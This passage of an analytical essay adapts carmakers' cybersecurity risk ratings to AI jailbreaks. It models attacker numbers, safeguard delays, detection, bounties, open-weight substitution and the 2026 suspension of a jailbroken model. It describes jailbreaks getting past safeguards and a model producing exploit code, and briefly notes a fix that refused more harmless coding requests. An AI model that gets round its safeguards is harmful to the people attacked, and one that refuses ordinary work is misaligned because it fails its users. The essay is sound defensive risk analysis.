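The result depends on the half-life, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks. The GPT-3.5 results allow a crude estimate for public ones. If the average success rate had declined steadily from March to November 2023, its half-life would have been about 3 months, and the best prompt's would have been nearly 8. But the success rates fell suddenly, and a jailbreak that nobody has posted should last longer. The essay cites an estimated median survival of about five years for software flaws that their finders keep secret, but developers replace AI models much faster than most software companies rewrite their code.

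The assumptions are also open to dispute. The essay assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack, though it notes that some developers leave even common jailbreaks unfixed. If a developer doesn't react, using a jailbreak now does little to reduce its later value, so there's no reason to save it. The value of misuse could also grow faster or slower than one unit per doubling. Most importantly, the formula assumes that an attacker must choose between using a jailbreak now and using it later, but an attacker who can use it a few times unnoticed can do both. A criminal who needs money this month will also probably prefer a smaller profit now to a chance of a larger one next year.

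There is some direct evidence that attackers keep jailbreaks secret. Shen and colleagues traced one family of jailbreaks that began on Discord, a chat service with private groups, and took 142 days to reach Reddit. The people who posted it had asked others to keep it off public sites to avoid detection. The group could use the jailbreak all along, so this was a delay in sharing, and it is little evidence about well-funded attackers. The smart-card rules also allow for secrecy, as ENISA describes its assumption that people repeating an attack get the complete script as a worst case, which may not hold when the attackers are rival criminal groups.

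A secret jailbreak has few users, so each bears a large share of F. That restricts it to attackers who expect a large return, such as someone who plans to break into a company with valuable data. The first attacker's rating applies to them, and it should be based on what skilled testers have achieved. An analyst who scores a jailbreak as harder to find because none has appeared online may be mistaking secrecy for difficulty.

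## Step six: estimate how many people will try

The analyst in the carmakers' method never estimates how many people will try an attack. Once a jailbreak is in circulation, the break-in from the running example therefore has a risk value of 4 whether ten people use the jailbreak or ten thousand. Carmakers can usually manage without that estimate, but a company with millions of users needs it, because a tiny chance of success per person can still mean dozens of successes a year.

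### Why carmakers don't count attackers

The easiest attack path usually determines the single risk value, so a second path that is almost as easy doesn't change it, even though it raises an attacker's chance of success. If two independent paths each work 30% of the time, someone who tries both has a 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% chance of succeeding.

The reasons carmakers don't estimate the number of attempts are probably practical. They start rating attacks during design, years before the first sale, when there are no attacks to count. Most of the harm from an attack on one car is also limited to that car and the people around it. If a flaw can kill somebody at a junction, the carmaker has to deal with it whether it expects one attempt or twenty, so an estimate would rarely change the decision.

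The approach works less well for owners who tamper with their own cars. If an analyst rates one buyer's loss from a false odometer as moderate, the risk value can't exceed 3. But many cars are sold with false odometer readings, and NHTSA estimates that together these sales cost buyers more than $1 billion a year.

### From one risk value to an expected number

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for the expected harm from one type of attack in a year:

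E = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. To find out what AI adds, the analyst calculates E with and without AI for each type of attack, then adds up the differences.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Across the nine types of cyberattack it models, AI increased the risk through all four factors, and no single factor explained most of the increase. An analyst who looks only at how hard an attack is will therefore miss part of the change.

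P can also change more than one might expect, because a break-in has several stages that all have to work. An attack with five stages that each succeed 80% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding overall. If a model raises each stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%.

A small percentage change in N matters when N is already large. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $500 billion, 0.2% more attacks of the usual kind would add $1 billion of harm a year, and perhaps no one would rate any of the added attacks as severe.

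### How the uplift model works

The uplift model from Clymer and colleagues is the most fully explained method for a single chat model. It estimates how much extra harm novices do because the chat model is available. As before, novices have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Clymer and colleagues assume that shorter efforts never cause large-scale harm.

The calculation starts with a world in which the developer doesn't release the model. Experts estimate a, the number of attempts per year, and D, the average damage from a successful one. They also draw a curve, p₀(t), for the chance that someone who spends t hours will succeed with the other tools available. Finally, they estimate how many people would spend each amount of time, which gives a distribution f(t). The baseline risk is

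R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Clymer and colleagues print the curve for the unprotected model in this formula, apparently by mistake, because the baseline is a world without the model.

The developer then tests a version of the model without safeguards to see how much faster a novice could work with it. That gives a second curve, p₁(t), which is higher than p₀(t) if the model is useful.

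Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Testers receive a set of harmful requests and try to get useful answers from the protected model, in whatever order they like. The developer records how many hours each tester needs for each number of answers and adds time for account bans. The result is E(r), the total time lost to safeguards over r requests. If a novice with an unprotected model would make Q requests an hour, the curve for the protected model, p₂(t), follows from

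p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

For example, a novice who makes one request every two hours spends 100 hours on 50 requests. If the safeguards add 30 hours to that, the novice has the same chance of success after 130 hours as after 100 hours without them.

The shape of E(r) depends on whether the jailbreak is universal. If it is, the novice loses time finding it and almost none afterwards. If every request needs a new jailbreak, the novice keeps losing time, and the safeguards slow a long project as much as a short one.

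The developer puts p₂(t) into the first formula in place of p₀(t) to get R₂, the risk with the protected model. The uplift is the difference:

U = R₂ − R₀

The hypothetical developer releases the model only if this number is below a limit that it set in advance.

### A thousand people and two safeguards

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 novices a year want to break into a company's network, and each will spend between 100 and 1,000 hours on it. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, so they all meet the definition of an attempt. Every 100 hours of work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success without the model, and 4 points with the unprotected model.

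One safeguard takes each person 10 hours to get past, and another takes 300 hours. Anyone who would do better without the model doesn't use it. The table shows the expected number of successful break-ins.

| Time each person will spend | People | No model | Unprotected model | 10-hour safeguard | 300-hour safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 500 | 5 | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| 200 hours | 300 | 6 | 24 | 22.8 | 6 |
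| 500 hours | 150 | 7.5 | 30 | 29.4 | 12 |
| 1,000 hours | 50 | 5 | 20 | 19.8 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 23.5 | 94 | 90 | 37 |
| Uplift | | | 70.5 | 66.5 | 13.5 |

The 10-hour safeguard prevents 4 of the 70.5 extra break-ins, or about 6%. The 300-hour safeguard prevents 57, or 81%. If a break-in costs the victim €100,000 on average, the remaining uplift is €6.65 million a year with the first safeguard and €1.35 million with the second.

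The 300-hour safeguard makes the model useless to the 800 people who would spend 200 hours or less. They use other tools instead and still manage 11 break-ins. The 50 most patient people account for two-thirds of the remaining uplift.

The rule about going without the model is an addition to Clymer and colleagues' equations. Taken literally, those equations imply that all 800 people waste their time on a jailbreak and fail. The total would be 26 break-ins instead of 37, and the uplift would be only 2.5. The calculation would then credit the safeguards with preventing 11 break-ins that don't need the model. Anyone who builds such a calculation should check that p₂(t) never falls below p₀(t).

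### The same calculation at the roadside

Suppose ten people in a region want cars to miss a stop sign. Eight don't care who notices, so they knock the sign down or put a bag over it, however good the car's software is. The other two want a printed pattern that human drivers will ignore, and each will spend 200 hours on it. If their chance of success rises as fast as it did with the unprotected chat model, each has an 8% chance, and the expected number of working patterns is 0.16. A software change that adds 10 hours to each person's work lowers this to 0.152, and one that adds 300 hours lowers it to zero.

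If an analyst has underestimated the number of attackers by a factor of five, correcting the error still gives fewer than one working pattern a year. For the jailbreak, the same correction raises the estimate from 66.5 extra break-ins to 332.5. The carmaker's decision doesn't depend on the count, because one working pattern could kill someone and the risk value is already 4 or 5.

The number of cars matters more than the number of attackers. In the earlier example of a busy junction, a working pattern made 50 cars a day miss the sign. That adds up to 700 cars if a road crew removes the pattern after two weeks, but only 50 if the crew removes it after a day. Publishing the pattern would bring in more attackers, but probably far fewer than publishing a jailbreak would, because each attacker still has to travel to a junction.

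### Guesses, patient attackers and shared jailbreaks

An obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one type of attack, then asked again after the experts had discussed their disagreements. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the attempts each would make, than about the probability of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a limit.

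A developer can choose between two safeguards without knowing how many novices will try, but it needs that number to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. If the true number is 100 or 10,000 instead of 1,000, every figure in the table changes by a factor of ten, but the 300-hour safeguard still prevents 81% of the uplift.

The time people are willing to spend doesn't cancel out in the same way. If all 1,000 people would spend 1,000 hours, the 300-hour safeguard would prevent only 40% of the uplift. Expert surveys are a weak source for this distribution, and records of how long real offenders prepared would be better where they exist.

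The uplift model also assumes a fixed number of attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the method by one of the organisations behind it, predicts that the number of people trying to get around safeguards will increase after release. The AI model may also attract people who would never have tried without it. If 500 such people each spent 100 hours, they would add 18 break-ins with the 10-hour safeguard and none with the 300-hour safeguard. All 18 would count as uplift because these people have no baseline.

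A ten-hour delay matters very little to someone who plans for months. In the example, the chance of success for someone with 1,000 hours falls from 40% to 39.6%. A safeguard that experts can beat in an afternoon may still put off casual users, but it hardly affects a serious project. To deter serious attackers, the delay has to be comparable to the time they are prepared to spend.

One partial reply is that a novice will probably need longer than the experts whose hours the developer measured. Another is that someone searching for a jailbreak sends many suspicious prompts before finding one that works, which gives the developer a chance to notice and close the account. Neither helps much if the attacker can buy the jailbreak, because the uplift model measures effort in time and doesn't account for money separately.

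The model does not cover skilled groups, although they also misuse chat models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state groups, criminals, spyware sellers and politically motivated individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

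A 300-hour delay is only 6% of the 5,000 hours a group like that might spend on a campaign. An analyst can do a separate calculation for skilled groups, assuming a small number of groups, a high baseline chance of success and much more harm per success. It will probably show that delay is the wrong defence against them and that the developer has to rely more on detecting their activity.

With AI, novices can also do more of what once required experts. Anthropic reports that several criminals working separately and a political activist with stolen access keys each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A curve that experts drew for novices in 2025 is probably already too low. Skilled attackers benefit too, though. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled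 attackers more.

The most serious objection to the worked example is that one shared jailbreak removes the delay for everyone. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak that gets past the 300-hour safeguard, the expected number of break-ins over a year rises from 37 to 94, the same as with no safeguard. The uplift model assumes that the 1,000 people's attempts are independent, but they aren't if everyone can use a jailbreak that one person found.

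Clymer and colleagues deal with this in a separate simulation. Novices start their attempts on random dates, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. People who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue faster. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because large-scale harm takes a long time to prepare. They assume that the jailbreak doesn't attract anyone new, so the real delay might be shorter.

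Three months is also far too optimistic for break-ins. Anthropic describes a case in which a criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The two-week minimum for an attempt suits a project such as making a weapon, but the analyst should choose a shorter one for cyberattacks. This counts more people, and it makes even a 10-hour delay matter more to the least patient of them.

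### Attackers can choose a different model

So far the example has only one model. In reality, someone who meets a 300-hour safeguard can look for a model that is easier to use. FAR.AI's tests showed how much the effort needed to find a jailbreak differs between models.

Suppose there is also a weaker model without safeguards, which adds 2 percentage points rather than 4 to the chance of success for every 100 hours. Each of the 1,000 people picks whichever route gives them the best chance.

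| Models available | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.5 |
| Only the weaker model, unprotected | 47 |
| Both, unprotected | 94 |
| Both, with a 300-hour safeguard on the stronger one | 51 |
| Both, with a 300-hour safeguard on each | 37 |

Rating a model as if no other existed exaggerates both how many break-ins its safeguards prevent and how many the model adds. A developer who rated the stronger model this way would conclude that its safeguard prevents 57 break-ins. The true figure is 43, because many of the people the safeguard blocks get help from the weaker model. The developer would also conclude that the protected model adds 13.5 break-ins, when the true figure is 4.

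The second-to-last row also depends on how good the weaker model is. If it becomes as good as the stronger one and still has no safeguards, the total goes back to 94 and the stronger model's safeguards prevent nothing. The stronger model's developer wouldn't see this in its own tests, since neither its model nor its safeguards would have changed.

Anterola and colleagues collect statements in which developers acknowledge this problem. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society effectively only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. As the table shows, a safeguard on only the weaker model leaves the total at 94, because everyone uses the stronger one. If the stronger model already has a safeguard, adding the same one to the weaker model prevents another 14 break-ins.

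OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour through what it calls marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what is already possible. The 4 in the example is a marginal risk. Marginal risk is reasonable to calculate, but competitors could each use it to excuse weak safeguards, as they could with the dominance test. An analyst should therefore report the total number of break-ins as well as the developer's share.

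How a developer releases a model also affects how many people will try to attack it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through an ordinary account. The factor is lower if only trusted customers have access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into their own attack software. The method is useful, but the factors are the team's illustrative guesses, and the team describes the evidence for this part of its harm model as the weakest.

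### What attackers used in 2026

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many attackers avoid the best-protected models. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It said attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

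A chat model's safeguards have no effect on an attacker who runs an open model instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user whose updates suggested that Chinese law enforcement had carried out an operation against a prime minister without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, especially Chinese ones. This is a single case of political harassment, not hacking, but it is a clear example of attackers continuing without a particular developer's help.

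Other attackers still want to use the leading commercial models, but anonymously. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that opens accounts automatically, abuses free trials and switches to a new account when an old one stops working. Earlier in the year, Google had found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. One reseller can therefore find a jailbreak and sell the results to customers who never see it. The reseller also handles any identity check, so the developer learns nothing about the person using the answers.

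Some attackers use other people's access. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. In both cases somebody else pays for the queries, so a safeguard that makes a jailbreak more expensive does little to deter the attacker.

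Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no malicious cyber activity on its more capable and better protected Fable and Mythos models. This is weak evidence that attackers choose easier targets, because the Fable models were available for only part of the period and Anthropic can report only what it detects. The company also says it selected the most notable cases, so nobody can use them to estimate the number of attackers.

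Figures from markets for misuse also need careful interpretation. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a Russian study of the leaked source code of one "hacker AI" service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. The service ran on an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions. It mostly retold public articles about cybersecurity and lacked the automatic scanning and virus writing it advertised.

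An analyst who counted all 4,000 registrations as attackers would get a figure twenty times the number of paying customers. The 200 who paid got little or no uplift from what they bought, but they showed they were willing to spend money on misuse, and some may now be looking for a service that works.

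## Step seven: keep the rating current after release

The number of attackers, the jailbreaks in circulation and the other models available all change after a release, so a rating starts to go out of date as soon as the analyst finishes it. Risk also depends on how quickly the developer responds. A developer that notices a jailbreak and blocks it the next day faces less risk than one that first learns of it from the news, even if both jailbreaks received the same total score.

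### What each defender sees and can change

A carmaker rarely learns that somebody has stuck a pattern on a stop sign. The car's software finds no sign, just as on most stretches of road, so it may have nothing unusual to log. The carmaker might find out if the car compared its camera's results with a map and reported the difference, if a driver complained, or if investigators looked closely after a crash. UNECE's regulation requires carmakers to monitor vehicles after registration and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, within the limits of drivers' privacy rights. This monitoring works better against owners who plug in a device, as Tesla's search for unlocked features showed, than against a stranger who never touches the car.

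Every prompt to a commercial chat model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can screen it before the model answers and search it again later. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes offline classifiers, which can be slower and more powerful than the real-time ones because no customer is waiting for them. The provider may still not recognise an attack, because a working jailbreak has already got past the real-time safeguards and the conversation may look like a penetration tester's.

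| | Carmaker, pattern on a sign | Provider of a chat model | Publisher of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Whatever the cars log and send back | Every prompt and answer | Nothing from private copies |
| Whom it can shut out | Nobody, since the attacker has no account | The account holder, who may come back under another name | Nobody |
| What it can change | The recognition software, car by car | The safeguards, for all users at once | Only later versions |
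| What still works afterwards | The pattern, on cars without the fix | Jailbreaks that nobody has noticed | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

The carmaker's repair is slower for both legal and practical reasons. The carmaker must notify the approval authority of any modification that affects the cybersecurity performance of the vehicle type, and the authority may ask for more tests. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that a separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. The fix then has to reach each car, over the air or in a workshop. If a tenth of the unrepaired cars got it every week, 35% would still lack it after ten weeks. A road crew can peel off the pattern much sooner, but that protects cars only at that junction.

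### A score for being caught

None of the five attack-potential factors directly measures the chance that someone catches the attacker, but some can reflect it indirectly. The sign has a moderate window of opportunity because ten minutes of work on it attracts attention, and an analyst can add the delay from account bans to a jailbreak's elapsed time.

Suppose an analyst adds a sixth factor for any detection not yet counted. It scores 0 if nobody is likely to notice in time, 4 if someone may well notice partway through, and 10 if someone will almost certainly stop the attack.

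| Attack | Sum without the factor | Score for detection | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger develops a sign pattern | 14, medium | 0 | 14, medium |
| Stranger reuses a working pattern | 4, high | 0 | 4, high |
| Team searches for a jailbreak in a well-defended model | 15, medium | 10 | 25, very low |
| Customer repeats a known jailbreak | 3, high | 4 | 7, high |

The sign's ratings don't change, because the stranger can develop the pattern in private and the window of opportunity rating already accounts for the visit to the junction. The feasibility rating for the jailbreak's first attacker drops two levels, which lowers the risk value from 3 to 1 for a major impact. The follower's feasibility stays high, and would stay high even with the full 10 points.

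The difference between the two jailbreak rows comes from the number of prompts. If the provider catches each suspicious prompt with probability q, and the chances are independent, the probability of sending n prompts without getting caught is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each prompt has a 0.5% chance of being detected (q), someone who needs 1,000 prompts to find a jailbreak has a 0.7% chance of finishing unnoticed. Someone who later copies the jailbreak and needs only 20 prompts has a 90% chance. The 0.7% figure understates the first attacker's chances, since an attacker can spread the search over many accounts or do most of it on an open-weight model.

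It's probably better not to put the sixth score into the sum. The boundaries between the feasibility levels assume five factors, so an extra one makes every attack look harder, and the 10 points claim a detection rate that the developer may never have measured. Detection also has a second benefit, which has nothing to do with the attacker's effort: it lets the defender end the attack for everybody. An analyst can record that as the time an attack stays usable:

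exposure = time to notice + time to prepare a fix + time for the fix to reach users

For the sign, the first and last terms are long. For a chat model, the last term is close to zero, so the total depends almost entirely on how soon the developer learns of the jailbreak and how long it takes to prepare a fix.

### What reopens a rating

Breier and Hou list three events that should reopen a decision about a hardware attack. The first is a change in the architecture or attacker profiles. The second is a new entry in the carmaker's list of secret keys or its list of security decisions, such as whether to accept an update. The third is a newly published attack on a component family that the vehicle uses. The carmaker has to watch for such attacks throughout the support period.

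UNECE's regulation requires the manufacturer to have processes for keeping its risk assessment current and checking whether its countermeasures still work against new threats. When a threat needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define. At least once a year, it must report its findings, including new attacks, to the authority or the authority's technical service and confirm that its countermeasures are still effective. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security management, which is valid for at most three years.

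These duties extend until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. It is less clear how authorities would enforce them. A May 2026 document listed by GlobalAutoRegs contains a request for guidance on the legal basis for requirements that continue after production ends, and on which authority those requirements address.

Most of the events have a counterpart for a chat model.

| Event for a vehicle | Event for a chat model | What to rate again |
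|---|---|---|
| New architecture | New model, new tools for it, or a new product built on it | Harm and feasibility |
| New attacker profile | Looser safeguards for vetted customers, or publication of the weights | Access and elapsed time |
| New key or security decision | New exemption from a classifier, or a classifier that other safeguards rely on | Attack paths around it |
| Published attack on a similar component | Someone reports, sells or posts a jailbreak for this model or a related one | The follower's effort |
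| No close counterpart | A weaker or open-weight model gains the same ability | What the jailbreak adds to other tools |

The last row can raise or lower a rating. A jailbreak may no longer matter once another tool does the same job, or it may become important after a competitor fixes the easier model that attackers preferred.

Anthropic's 2025 report contains a similar list for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One sign of trouble on the list, which carmakers don't have, is that universal jailbreaks may become worth more to buyers than the company pays for reports of them. If a change could materially weaken the argument that the safeguards are sufficient, a named officer has to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic also reassesses the whole argument at least once a year. If its output classifiers go down and the model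 answers harmful requests, Anthropic treats this as somewhat like a public universal jailbreak but worse. An analyst who has given credit for a classifier should therefore suspend that credit during an outage.

### Reports, bounties and retrained classifiers

Developers depend on outsiders to report jailbreaks that their monitoring misses. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relied on in-product feedback buttons, which have no field for describing a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model gave step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated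 reply.

Liability may explain part of this, because a record of a reported danger could later help someone sue the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible motive but have no direct evidence that it drove any company's decision.

Bounties pay people to look for attacks. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in the weapons domain. In an earlier public challenge, the four people who got answers to all eight test questions needed about 50 hours on average. At that pace, the top payment works out to $520 an hour. Anthropic also runs its monitoring on bounty hunters' traffic, which shows whether it would have noticed them. The drawback is that participants need Anthropic's express consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has already fixed, so they may not be able to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

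Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but has fewer restrictions. Anyone can submit a report without a secrecy agreement, share it with other developers, and publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, notify every affected company, and publish how long each took to respond. Without published response times, outside analysts have to rely on what developers choose to measure. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws in a similar way since 1988.

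The most useful measurement comes from Anthropic's 2025 report. The team took about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written to attack its classifiers and split them by date. A language model generated many variations of the earlier half, and the team trained a new classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53% against the new classifier.

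Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. The company expects such adjustments to take 1 to 10 days in practice, and weeks or months if an attack exposes a fundamental weakness. The fix also raised the false alarm rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test somewhat favours the defender because the later attacks came from the same testing effort as the earlier ones.

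Anthropic expected in 2025 that, for weapons-related requests, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If that forecast held for the invented example of 1,000 novices, we would expect about 43 to 48 break-ins a year, compared with 37 if no such jailbreak became public and 94 if one were available all year. This assumes that attackers work at a steady rate. If they save their requests for days when a jailbreak works, the number is higher.

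### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak took a leading model off the market within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. A source close to the company told the news site Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

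Amazon researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told Anthropic first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

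Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a national security threat without giving details. Officials described trying for about 24 hours to get a voluntary withdrawal, according to a Politico account relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

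That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone.

The government gave several reasons. Officials thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and We Got This Covered reports that one told Politico the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, so others did not pose the same threat. Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. The Axios source complained of a "lack of seriousness", and a senior official who spoke to Lawrence described "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export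 controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

A China-linked group was also suspected of having gained access to Mythos, according to a single unnamed source in Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. Trust was low before the launch, partly because of a dispute over which organisations could use Mythos.

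Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for the one exploit. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

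By the dominance test, Anthropic's argument is strong for the outputs in the report but weaker for what else the same technique might have unlocked. A task that even a small model can do is a poor test of whether a jailbreak exposes abilities that only the strongest model has. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities. That may well be right, but Anthropic had a great deal to gain from that conclusion. The officials never published evidence to the contrary.

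Anthropic fixed this with a new classifier, which it trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Miller's (2026) *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of its security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic then set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and began work with other companies on what became the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

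ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic's objection at the time to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". As in a vehicle recall, the product was already in use when somebody found a weakness, and the maker had to correct every unit, including those that nobody had attacked. But owners can usually keep driving a recalled car until a workshop repairs it, and some never bring it in. The suspension was more like an order to stop driving every car of one model the same night, because Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone in one evening and came back with the fix for everyone.

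Carmakers also know in advance what their approval authority expects, even if "reasonable timeframe" is vague. There was no agreed threshold for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, and the government used export law. A legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that this put the order on "very shaky legal ground". The controls lasted 18 days. Judging by Anthropic's 2025 response times, training the classifier probably took only a small part of that. An analyst estimating the cost of a jailbreak to a developer should therefore include the time needed to convince a regulator as well as to write a fix.

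### Copies that nobody can recall

Central repair works only while the developer controls the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't ban them, retrain their classifiers or take the model back. The maker of a car without the latest update can at least write to its registered keeper. The follower's rating for an open-weight model is permanent, because a method that removes the safeguards from one copy will keep working on all the others.

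Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards are useful. Suppose the best open models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If that gap stays the same, a safeguard on the leading closed model can keep a new cyber capability from attackers for roughly half a year. After that, they can download an open model with about the same ability and don't need a jailbreak.

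A half-year lead is still useful because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent, which was the purpose of giving Mythos to selected companies first. Response time matters so much because a public jailbreak gives attackers early access for as long as it works. Over six and a half months, or about 200 days, a jailbreak that works for 10 days gives them access for 5% of the period, while one that works for 60 days gives them access for 30%.

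The true lag probably varies between tasks, and it could quickly grow or shrink. Estimates of the lag also compare what the models can do, rather than what an attacker can get out of them. If the closed model's safeguards hold, the best open model may already be more useful to an attacker, even though it is less capable.

### Ratings without an expiry date

Analysts often treat a rating as a permanent property of the product. The clearest sign is a risk register that lists a feasibility level without the date, model version or test that supports it. Another is a rating that stays at "medium" after somebody has posted the jailbreak, because the analyst scored the first attacker but never scored a follower who reuses it. The phrase "no known attack" is also suspicious if nobody has searched for attacks since the launch.

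A developer that restores the old rating as soon as it blocks a reported jailbreak may make the same error in reverse. Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and slightly altered copies may still get through, as they did after the GPT-3.5 update that Shen and colleagues tested. The developer should test rebuilt versions of the jailbreak before lowering the rating. It should also check how many more honest requests the new classifier refuses.

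A yearly review alone is too slow to keep a rating current, since an open-weight model could match the rated one well before the review is due. For the jailbreak in the running example, three months is a sensible maximum for the rating to last. The entry would give medium feasibility for a first attacker and high for a follower, name the version of the model and its classifiers, and lapse early if either changes or a credible report arrives. The rating of the stop sign attack can last until the carmaker changes the camera or its software, or until someone publishes a pattern that works on it. Even if neither happens, the carmaker should repeat its road tests before each yearly report to the authority, because the camera may miss a sign without reporting it.
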